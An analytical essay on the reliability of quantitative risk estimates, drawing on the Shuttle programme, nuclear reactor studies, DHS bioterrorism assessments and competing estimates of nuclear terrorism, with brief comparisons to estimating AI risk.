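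Officials also had a mathematical model in which erosion was proportional to the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. They took the exponent from the best fit to data on a similar material. The measurements differed from the fitted curve by up to a factor of two in either direction, and nobody could predict the strength of the gas jet. Giving the exponent to two digits therefore implied far more knowledge than anyone had.

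Estimates of the risk of failure in the Shuttle's main engines varied as widely as those for the whole vehicle. NASA management said 1 in 100,000 per flight, the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, NASA engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The disagreement was not simply between managers and engineers, since the manufacturer's engineers were closer to NASA management than to NASA's engineers.

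Feynman's own estimate for the engines covered faults that nobody had identified yet. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission takes about 500 seconds of engine time, his guess implies a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems that engineers knew about and had not solved. Analysts can sometimes count how often unforeseen failures have turned up before, even though they cannot list the ones missing from their model.

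The Shuttle case offers support to both sides of the dispute over risk numbers. The figure of 1 in 100,000 looked calculated, but no calculation supported it. Because managers had given a number, though, Feynman could convert it into 300 years of daily launches and compare it with the booster record. If NASA had kept only the word "remote", engineers and managers might both have accepted it. Still, exposing the gap did not prevent the accident. NASA kept flying the Shuttle after Teledyne objected to the low figures more than two years before the accident.

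*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the Challenger decision with decisions about AI. It considers the objection that the engineers had objective evidence and AI forecasters have none, and replies that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either. It adds that doing nothing is also a choice, and that imprecise and contested expert probabilities are all anyone has to guide it. The paper is right that a choice has to be made, but the engineers had data from nearly 2,900 rocket flights, which put them in a much better position than someone estimating the probability of the first event of its kind.

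### NASA's estimate in hindsight

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The second was Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 were correct, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be 39%. Under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million.

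The early flights were probably much more dangerous than the average. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimates the risk at different points in the programme, using NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper's summary of the results, which put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. If those figures are right, the engineers' estimate was too low for the early flights by a factor of about 10, and the managers' by a factor of about 10,000.

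The hindsight figures also come from a model, and the record can't confirm them. They imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, when there was one. If the figures are right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%, so NASA may have been lucky, or the figures may be somewhat too high.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell in steps after the accidents made those causes obvious. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimated that the risk fell by about 40% after Challenger and about 35% after Columbia. Between the two accidents, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%.

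Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed risk assessment would have predicted in 1986. They took the hindsight model and gave booster failures and debris strikes, which had caused the two accidents, the low probabilities they have in the latest assessment. They concluded that the real risk before the Challenger launch was 1 in 10, about five times the roughly 1 in 50 that such an assessment would have predicted. The comparison is hypothetical and assumes that analysts in 1986 would have considered booster failure as unlikely as analysts did after the redesign. If it is roughly right, a careful study would have missed most of the risk, but its estimate would still have been 2,000 times closer to the real risk than the managers' estimate.

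More elaborate methods did not always produce better estimates. An early analysis by Robert Weatherwax, who co-wrote the Teledyne study, put the risk at 1 in 35. A 1998 assessment of limited scope, made after 17 years of flights, put it at 1 in 234.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a general reason to distrust very small estimates. When a study puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

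P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the study says 1 in a million, there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it does. The total is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million. That is 11 times the published figure, and ten-elevenths of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong. Making the study's own calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

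A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

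They divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors include simple mistakes, which the NRC's three kinds of uncertainty don't cover.

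Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Critics had raised a similar worry about an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, which they thought could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. A safety study used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, and nobody would be around to observe this if it hadn't. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a corrected analysis,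 which put the risk even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the risk is higher.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as easily lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities but not for tiny ones, because almost any value that replaces one in a billion will be higher. The correction therefore matters little for moderate risks. If the study had said 10% instead of 1 in a million, the same doubts would have lowered the total only to 9.9%. Many estimates in debates about AI are of this size, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster "are very far from tiny".

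A harder problem is that the formula replaces one uncertain number with three. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe if an argument is wrong in some unspecified way, and Ord and colleagues call it the most difficult part to estimate. The formula is more useful for working backward from an acceptable level of risk, as they do for the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed must be no more than about 0.15%. The study's defenders then have to give a reason to believe the probability is that low, and "we found no mechanism" may or may not be good enough.

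The missing number can sometimes be estimated from past cases. Suppose a NASA manager in 1985 was 90% sure of the official figure of 1 in 100,000. For the 10% chance that the engineers' judgment was wrong, he could have used the ordinary rocket failure rate of 1 in 50. His overall estimate would then have been about 1 in 500, or 200 times the official figure. Even if he remained confident in his engineers, he could have seen that the official figure was indefensible.

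Critics also say that the reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel. They also argue that analysis is still useful, because a separate argument can reduce the remaining doubt. If two independent arguments both support 1 in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. The total risk in the example then falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Two studies that share data or methods reduce the doubt much less, as with the German reactor study that agreed with WASH-1400.

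### Whether anyone can validate the estimates

*Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) goes further and argues that there is too little evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. Defenders of the method can blame a bad assessment on analysts who failed to apply it properly, but Rae and colleagues answer that this helps only if somebody can reliably find the flaws in a particular assessment. They propose a maturity model, which grades assessments by the flaws they have avoided. A regulator can use it to decide which studies to reject, but an analyst who avoids every known mistake can still have too little data for an accurate answer.

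An estimate of total risk may be roughly right even when the estimates of its causes are wrong. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding tested their method on the American Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage. They predicted a 4.46% chance of failure, and the actual rate was 6.67%. They considered that reasonable agreement, but their scores for the underlying causes were significantly off. The agreement is also weak evidence that the method works. If 6.67% means one failure in 15 launches, the record would fit any true rate from under 1% to over 30%.

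Defenders can reply that analysts can test parts of a model before a catastrophe happens. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model that predicts rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones. Feynman made the same point about the Shuttle. If its loss rate was as high as 1 in 100, near failures should have appeared early, and they did, in the eroded seals. Such evidence is harder to get for deliberate misuse, because attackers hide their failed attempts and adapt to defences.

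### Causes that a chain of failures leaves out

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the models themselves. Fault trees and event trees describe an accident as a chain of failures, and she thinks they miss accidents caused by bad design, poor management, or parts that all work as intended but interact badly.

A 1999 Titan IV launch shows what she means. Someone preparing the flight software entered an exponent as 0 instead of 1, and the upper stage lost roll control and left its satellite in a useless orbit. According to Williams and colleagues, the people checking the software didn't understand it well enough to notice the error, the tests used default values instead of the real ones, and launch staff saw something unusual but didn't follow it up properly. The computer ran the software as written, so a fault tree built from component failure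 rates would have had no rate for this error.

Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first write down the constraints the system must meet to be safe, such as "the software flies only with verified constants". They then look for ways designers, managers, operators or software could violate each one, including gradually, as people relax their standards. They can start before a detailed design exists. The method produces a list of dangerous situations and the controls needed to prevent them, but no probability, so it cannot show whether the risk exceeds a threshold.

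Williams and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis. They cite two NASA risk assessments, made a dozen or more years after the first flight, that were far more optimistic than the hindsight figures, and they attribute much of the optimism to leaving out human causes. But they find Leveson's method impractical for an entire rocket, since her analysis of the 1999 software error alone ran to 30 pages. They also reject her suggestion that quantifying how future human actions will affect reliability may be impossible. Their own method scores a new project against the human mistakes behind 54 past failures and incidents. The Titan result only weakly supports those scores, but it isn't evidence that nobody can do better.

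The same difficulty arises for AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but can't divide a modern AI system this way. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They still think probabilistic assessment is worth adapting, provided analysts trace how a system's capabilities could lead to harm instead of listing parts that could break.

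### Core melts after Fukushima

Nuclear power now has a long enough record to test WASH-1400's most important absolute estimate, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is one in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Other ways of counting give quite different answers.

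| What is counted | Record | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of WASH-1400's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 in 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 in 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl | 2 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents from risks that analysts had modelled | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

If WASH-1400's uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way also applies to its core-melt estimate, the upper end of the range is 1 in 4,000. The observed rate is just below that if we count three accidents, and above it if we count five melted cores. Counting cores better matches what the study estimated, which was a rate per reactor. But the same wave caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

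Chance could explain part of the gap. At 1 in 20,000, the probability of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is about 4%. At the 1 in 240,000 implied by EPRI's correction, it is about 1 in 26,000. The worldwide record is therefore some evidence against WASH-1400's estimate and much stronger evidence against the claim that the estimate was too high. However, both studies were about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no close American equivalent. If American plants had run for roughly 3,700 reactor-years by the end of 2011, WASH-1400's rate gives a 17% chance of at least one core melt in the United States, and one did occur, at Three Mile Island.

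The third row of the table is the least reliable, because the count stops just after an accident, which inflates the rate. Benjamin and colleagues use this row to argue that the risk was higher in the early years, and conclude that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times what WASH-1400 predicted.

In the last row, Benjamin and colleagues leave out Three Mile Island because inadequate control room instruments, which WASH-1400 had not modelled, turned a malfunction into a core melt. They leave out Chernobyl because operators took harmful actions of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. With only Fukushima left, the estimate looks nearly perfect, but an earthquake started that accident, and WASH-1400 had left earthquakes out of its total. Excluding Three Mile Island is also debatable, since Wellock thinks WASH-1400 foresaw that kind of accident.

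The sociologist John Downer argues that institutions explain away failed estimates. They can blame operators who broke the rules, point out that the reactor was a foreign design, or say that engineers have since fixed the defect. Each explanation may be true, and Chernobyl really was a different kind of reactor. But if every accident is a special case, no accident can count against the estimate. A fair test would fix in advance which reactors and kinds of accident the estimate covers. Anyone who later excludes Chernobyl for its design should also exclude the reactor-years of all similar plants that ran without a core melt.

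Benjamin and colleagues use the exclusions to measure how much risk such studies tend to miss, not to defend WASH-1400, and recommend adding a margin for the missed risk. Early in a programme, the real risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, 3 times for the American Atlas, and 5 times for the Shuttle. For the Delta rocket the two were about equal, because engineers had built it from an older rocket, Thor, whose worst faults they had already found. A regulator who accepts a loss once in 1,000 flights might therefore demand an estimate of 1 in 5,000 from a new design. The margin puts a number on completeness uncertainty, which the NRC considered impossible for any particular unknown failure, but the number is only as good as the comparison with earlier machines, none of which had an opponent trying to make it fail.

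### Combining probabilities with fixed requirements

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer and former NRC commissioner, defends quantitative risk assessment as an input to decisions rather than the sole basis for them. A regulator who reads that a plant has a core-melt frequency of 1 in 20,000 also looks at which sequences contribute most, what the analysts assumed, and how much margin and backup the plant has, so an error in the total does limited damage. Benjamin Buchbinder, who ran NASA's new risk programme after Challenger, similarly told IEEE Spectrum that the method's real value lay in understanding a system and its weaknesses.

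This is a good defence of numbers used in that way, but it doesn't cover the 1 in 5 billion in the NRC's 1975 press release or the 1 in 100,000 that NASA gave Congress. Buchbinder himself admitted that large uncertainties are no comfort to a decision-maker who wants a simple answer to whether a system is safe enough. Where a rule compares an estimate directly with a limit, the estimate does determine the decision unless the rule has other requirements.

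In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic requirements. A system must meet these requirements however unlikely the event they guard against.

The two emergency pumps that draw water through one shared valve show why engineers want both safety rules and quantitative analysis. If a rule requires that no single failure stop the emergency water, the owner has to install a second valve on a separate line, however rarely the first one sticks. This protects the plant even if the valves stick more often than estimated. If they stick 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, both will stick together only 1 time in 10,000, provided they fail independently. But the rule doesn't cover a maintenance crew that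 damages both pumps. Only an analysis that includes common causes would show that emergency cooling still fails about 1 time in 1,000.

Fixed requirements can also be wrong, because deciding which event a plant must withstand involves a judgment about probability, even if nobody writes it down. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit it was more than twice as high.

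Organisations can bend a fixed rule as easily as an estimate. Feynman describes how NASA certified the turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to use the engine. NASA first applied the rule to separate components instead of whole engines. After some blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit there, although about two-thirds of the blade sets tested for longer had cracked. Finally, officials argued that a crack wasn't a failure unless the blade broke. Under that definition no engine had failed, although the safety factor of two was gone.

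Safety guarantees are harder to provide for AI than probabilistic estimates. Touzet and colleagues want developers to give firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, but concede that current systems are too opaque to support strong ones. They call for research into systems that engineers can prove safe. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that analysts with little or no historical data place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. This removes meaningless digits and makes it easier for experts to agree, but they can still choose the wrong band, as the Shuttle's managers would have done by four orders of magnitude, according to NASA's later estimate.

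## Estimates of bioterrorism and nuclear terrorism

Unlike pumps and rocket boosters, which fail for physical reasons, terrorists can look at the defences before they choose what to attack. In the 2000s the US government and several scholars nevertheless tried to estimate the risk of terrorist attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. The methods ranged from an opinion survey to a large computer model derived from the reactor studies.

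### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment on 31 January 2006 and published the report that October, according to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. A presidential directive had made DHS responsible for such assessments, which were meant to help the government divide money among its biodefence programmes.

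DHS used an event tree, as WASH-1400 had for reactor accidents. The tree started with a group's decision to attack. Later branches covered which weapon and target the group chose, whether it succeeded in preparing the attack, whether the authorities stopped it, and how many people were harmed. Experts supplied many of the probabilities.

Some of these branches are chance events, such as whether the police happen to notice a plot, and others are the attackers' decisions. Experts might estimate that a group would pick one kind of target 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the tree would keep those figures however much the government spent on protecting the first.

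DHS asked the National Research Council to review the work. The resulting report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), concluded that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the probability models were needlessly complicated. The models also had far more detail than the data could support, which is a form of false precision.

The committee objected mainly that DHS had treated the decisions of intelligent adversaries as random events with fixed probabilities. It recommended modelling terrorists as people who watch American defences and adapt to them in pursuit of their own goals, and it described several methods from outside experts. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. The committee also thought DHS had given too little attention to managing the risk. The two complaints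 are connected, because a model whose attackers never react can't be used to estimate how much a new defence would achieve.

In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS said it greatly valued the review and would adopt any parts that were credible and substantiated, which left it room to reject the rest.

### Attackers who switch targets

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a group attacks one of two targets. The group is equally likely to choose either, and an attack on either would kill 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 100 a year. The government then protects the first target so well that no attack on it can succeed.

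In a model with fixed probabilities, half the attacks still go to the protected target and fail, so the expected deaths fall to 50. But if the group notices the protection and attacks the second target instead, the expected deaths remain at 100 and the government's spending saves no lives. The expected deaths are 50 × (1 + *s*), where *s* is the share of attacks on the first target that move to the second. The fixed model assumes that *s* is zero. That may be correct for a group that hates one target in particular or cannot reach the other, but DHS's analysts made this assumption by using an event tree, without measuring *s*.

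This is a more serious problem than an uncertain input. The claim that a filter halves ransomware damage held only if the other factors stayed the same, but here protecting one target changes where attackers strike. If the second target is more crowded, protecting the first can increase expected deaths.

The error can also lead to buying the wrong protection. Suppose the same budget could instead partly protect both targets, so that half of all attacks on either one fail.

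| How the government spends the budget | Expected deaths if attackers never switch | Expected deaths if attackers always switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Full protection for one target | 50 | 100 |
| Half protection for both targets | 50 | 50 |

The fixed model rates the two plans as equal, and so gives the government no reason to avoid the one that may achieve nothing.

DHS also used a simpler method to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Analysts estimated each site's threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does), and multiplied the three. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that allocating money by such scores can fail to put it where it reduces risk most, partly because the formula leaves out correlations between its terms.

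Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability can rank two targets in the wrong order, as an invented example shows. The guards at one depot are careless in half of all years. Attackers notice, so in those years the probability of an attack is 9%, and 90% of attacks would succeed. In the other years, the probability of an attack is 1%, and 10% would succeed. The depot's average threat is 5% and its average vulnerability is 50%, so its score is 2.5%. A second depot has a threat of 6% and a vulnerability of 50% every year, so it scores 3% and looks more dangerous. But the first depot's true average risk of a successful attack is half of (0.09 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1), or 4.1%, which is higher than the second depot's 3%.

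Cox's alternative, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best once the attacker has responded. For the two targets above, the defender would look only at the last column of the table and choose half protection for both.

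Attackers may also know things that defenders don't. If a warehouse owner knows that one of her ten doors is unlocked each night, but not which one, she is perfectly calibrated in giving each door a 10% chance of being unlocked. A thief who tries one door at random gets in 10% of the time, but a thief who has watched the guard gets in every time. If the owner also uses 10% as the chance that a thief gets in, she can't correct that estimate by judging the doors better, because her error is about what the thief knows.

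### The defence of probabilistic analysis

*Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (Ezell and von Winterfeldt, 2009), a first reply to the critics, pointed out that governments and businesses had relied on probabilistic risk analysis for more than 30 years in industrial safety, environmental protection and medicine. But most of that record comes from fields in which the hazard doesn't change in response to the analysis.

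Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) gave a fuller and more conciliatory defence in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They accepted that terrorists, unlike nature or engineered systems, may adapt to defences, and called this a major challenge. They proposed keeping probabilistic analysis and adding other tools, including game theory, which works out what each side would do given the other's options.

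An event tree can represent attackers switching targets. Analysts could ask the experts how likely the group is to attack the second target if the government protects the first, and use the new figure when they evaluate that defence. Ten defences that the government can either adopt or not make 1,024 combinations, though, and the experts would have to reconsider the attackers' choices for each one. A model of the attackers' goals produces those answers automatically, but the analyst then has to guess the goals and how well informed and rational the attackers are.

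Defenders of the DHS approach also complained that the critics offered toy examples without showing that their methods would work on a problem of realistic size. The critics correctly answered that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence shows where to spend money. But this doesn't tell DHS how to compare dozens of weapons and targets by the next deadline. A practical compromise is to calculate the result for attackers who never switch and for attackers who always do, and to prefer defences that work reasonably well in both cases.

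### The Lugar survey and Allison's bets

No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire about such dangers to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" in the next ten years. The average answer was 29.2% and the median was 20%, according to *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005).

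The survey answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Four experts were certain an attack would happen, and without them the average would have been about 25%. The question also covered attacks by governments, although 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely to be responsible. No respondent thought their own country was spending too much on preventing the spread of such weapons, so the survey may have missed people who considered the danger exaggerated. Lugar wrote that he did not intend the survey as a scientific poll.

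Later writers soon dropped some of these qualifications when they cited the survey. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) collected examples, including a paper from the same year as the survey that gave 29.2% as the experts' average probability of a nuclear attack on the United States. The paper repeated the figure to one decimal place but omitted that it was for an attack "somewhere in the world".

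Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and one of the 85 respondents, had already published his own estimate. In a 2004 book he wrote that, without significant new preventive measures, terrorists were more likely than not to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the next decade. Allison (2018) explains in *Nuclear Terrorism* that the book's early draft had no such figure. Referees told him that policymakers would want to know the current likelihood of an attack, so he added his best judgment. He then bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost.

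He did not think the result proved him wrong. If a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, he argued, one toss that lands tails is very weak evidence about the coin's odds. He gave a second estimate of a 51% or higher chance of an attack before the end of 2024, which he said was based on gut feeling.

Allison's second estimate implies a higher annual risk than his first, although he described it as a second toss of the same coin. The first covered ten years, which implies a risk of about 6.9% a year. The second covered the seven years from the end of 2017, and 51% over seven years implies about 9.7% a year. He had therefore raised his estimate of the annual risk after 13 years without an attack. He may have had good reasons, since he lists new dangers such as North Korea's growing arsenal alongside the successes against al-Qaeda. But "better than even" describes both estimates, so readers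 have to calculate the annual risk to notice the change.

### Bunn's model

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) split the risk into steps that people could argue about separately. He offered the following values as one plausible example and invited readers to substitute their own.

| Input | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Groups with the will and some ability to try | 2 |
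| Chance per year that each group makes a serious attempt | 30% |
| Chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or enough material for one | 20% |
| Chance that the group then has a working weapon | 40% |
| Chance that it delivers and detonates the weapon | 70% |

The 20% is an average over four routes: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on a black market and a gift from a government. The last three rows multiply to 5.6% per attempt. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the risk over ten years is 29%. Bunn put the harm from an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is about $1.17 trillion per decade.

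The result is almost identical to the survey's average, which Bunn calls a coincidence. The match doesn't confirm the estimate, because other plausible inputs would have given a different result. Bunn counted three to six known attempts in the previous 15 years. Divided between two groups, that is a 10% to 20% chance per year that each group makes an attempt, which he raised to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts lowers the ten-year risk to between 11% and 21%. Keeping the 30% but halving both the chance of obtaining the material and the chance of making a weapon from it lowers the risk to 8%.

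An explicit model also lets readers find mistakes that they could not have found in Allison's gut feeling. In one example, Bunn considers a counterterrorism policy that removes 20% of the groups and lowers the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. He reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%. But he started from the 3.4% risk per year when he should have used the 5.6% risk per attempt. With the right figure, the risk falls to about 15%, so the policy cuts it by about half instead of two-thirds.

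The model also makes a fixed-probability assumption, that groups keep dividing their attempts among the four routes in the same proportions after security improves. Bunn recognizes that terrorists would probably choose whichever route looks best, and that they may respond to stronger security by becoming stronger themselves. In another example, better security makes three of the routes harder and attempts 20% rarer, and the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 14%. If the groups always took the route with the best chance of success, the risk would be about 41% before the improvements and 19% after. Both figures are higher, but better security still more than halves the risk because it makes the attractive routes harder at the same time.

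Bunn also writes that uncertainty about a model's structure is typically far larger than uncertainty about its inputs, and that he does not try to assess structural uncertainty in his article. His dispute with John Mueller shows how large it can be.

### Where Bunn and Mueller disagree

Mueller, a political scientist, thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is wildly exaggerated. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, he lists 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome in sequence. If it had a 50% chance of overcoming each one, which he considers heavily biased in the terrorists' favour, its overall chance would be 0.5²⁰, or less than one in a million. With a one in three chance at each obstacle, it would be less than one in three billion.

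These figures are per attempt, while Allison's is per decade, so they can't be compared without conversion. At Bunn's rate of six attempts per decade, Mueller's more generous figure becomes about 1 in 175,000 per decade. Bunn's estimate of 29% is some 50,000 times higher.

Almost all of this gap comes from the chance that an attempt succeeds, which Bunn puts at 1 in 18 and Mueller at 1 in a million. Mueller also doubts that al-Qaeda ever had much interest in nuclear weapons, but even if Bunn had assumed a hundredth as many attempts, his estimate of the risk would still be hundreds of times higher than Mueller's.

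Bunn and Mueller disagree most clearly about whether a group that already had the material could make a working weapon. Bunn assumes a 40% chance and cites a 1977 US government study, according to which a small group might manage it. Mueller quotes two Swiss physicists who concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Replacing Bunn's 40% with 1% lowers his ten-year risk from 29% to 0.8%, which is still well over a thousand times higher than Mueller's. To match Mueller's estimate by changing only this input, we would have to set it at about 1 in 150,000.

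The rest comes from how Mueller builds his chain. A group would need about an 87% chance of overcoming each of 20 obstacles to reach Bunn's 5.6%. Whether 87% or 50% is more reasonable depends on what counts as an obstacle. A 50% chance may look generous for each obstacle without making the product of all 20 generous. If Mueller had split each obstacle in two and kept the 50%, the overall probability would have fallen to one in a trillion, although the terrorists' task would be the same.

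The obstacles also aren't independent. A group that has passed the first ten is probably unusually capable, and so more likely to pass the next. Suppose 99% of groups have a 50% chance at each obstacle, and the other 1% are organised well enough to have a 90% chance. The average chance of passing the first obstacle is 50.4%, but the average chance of passing all 20 is about 1 in 800, over a thousand times higher than in Mueller's calculation. Nearly all of that chance comes from the capable 1%.

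Bunn's short chain could instead overestimate the risk. It has only three broad steps after the decision to try, so it is easy to forget how many things have to go right within each one. Mueller's list is a useful reminder of them, even if the probability he gets by multiplying his steps together is not credible.

Bunn hoped a model would focus the debate and show the basis for disagreements. The numbers did show that the dispute is over the probability of success, and part of it is a technical question that weapons specialists could examine. But there is little sign that the two sides moved closer. In 2017 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still told policymakers that terrorists' chance of acquiring a nuclear capacity was "vanishingly low", and a year later Allison published his estimate of at least 51%. Bunn and Mueller had divided the problem differently, so they could not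 compare their inputs line by line to decide which one to investigate. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras finds the same wide disagreement among estimates of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. He asks whether studying the risk can help policymakers even if nobody can determine its size.

Allison says it doesn't matter much whether the true odds are 51% or 15%, because the harm would be so great and prevention is cheap. Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, the programme pays for itself when the ten-year risk is above 0.5%. It would therefore pay for itself at Allison's figure, the survey's median, Bunn's 29% and even the 1% that Bunn attributes to some sceptical analysts. At Mueller's figure, it would prevent about $11 million of expected loss per decade at a cost of $10 billion. The decision is the same at 51% and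 15%, but it would change if the risk were one in a million rather than 1%. Mueller accepts that reducing even a small risk may be justified, but argues that at some point the risk becomes low enough to ignore.

### What two quiet decades can show

2024 ended without a nuclear terrorist attack, so Allison's second forecast failed too. Two decades without an attack had a 25% chance if the risk was 50% per decade, and were almost certain if it was close to zero. The record therefore favours a near-zero risk over a 50% risk by about 4 to 1, but it is much less informative about estimates lower than Allison's.

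| Risk per decade | Chance of two quiet decades | How strongly they favour a near-zero risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 4 to 1 |
| 29% | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 98% | 1.02 to 1 |

Someone who in 2004 thought a 50% risk and a near-zero risk equally plausible should now put 80% on the near-zero risk, while someone who then favoured the 50% risk by 10 to 1 should still favour it by 2.5 to 1. Nobody can use the years since 2004 to tell a risk of 1% per decade from a risk of 1 in 175,000, yet the spending decision depends on that difference.

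Allison writes that it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to show statistically that he was wrong. This is roughly right, since the usual 95% standard would require five. But a policymaker can adjust her opinion before that standard is met, and a ratio of 4 to 1 justifies some adjustment. Allison also suggests that the absence of an attack may reflect a lower risk rather than luck, since governments did a great deal after 2004 to secure nuclear material. His original estimate applied only if they didn't, so the years without an attack can't count against it, though they do count against his bets and his second forecast, which had no such condition.

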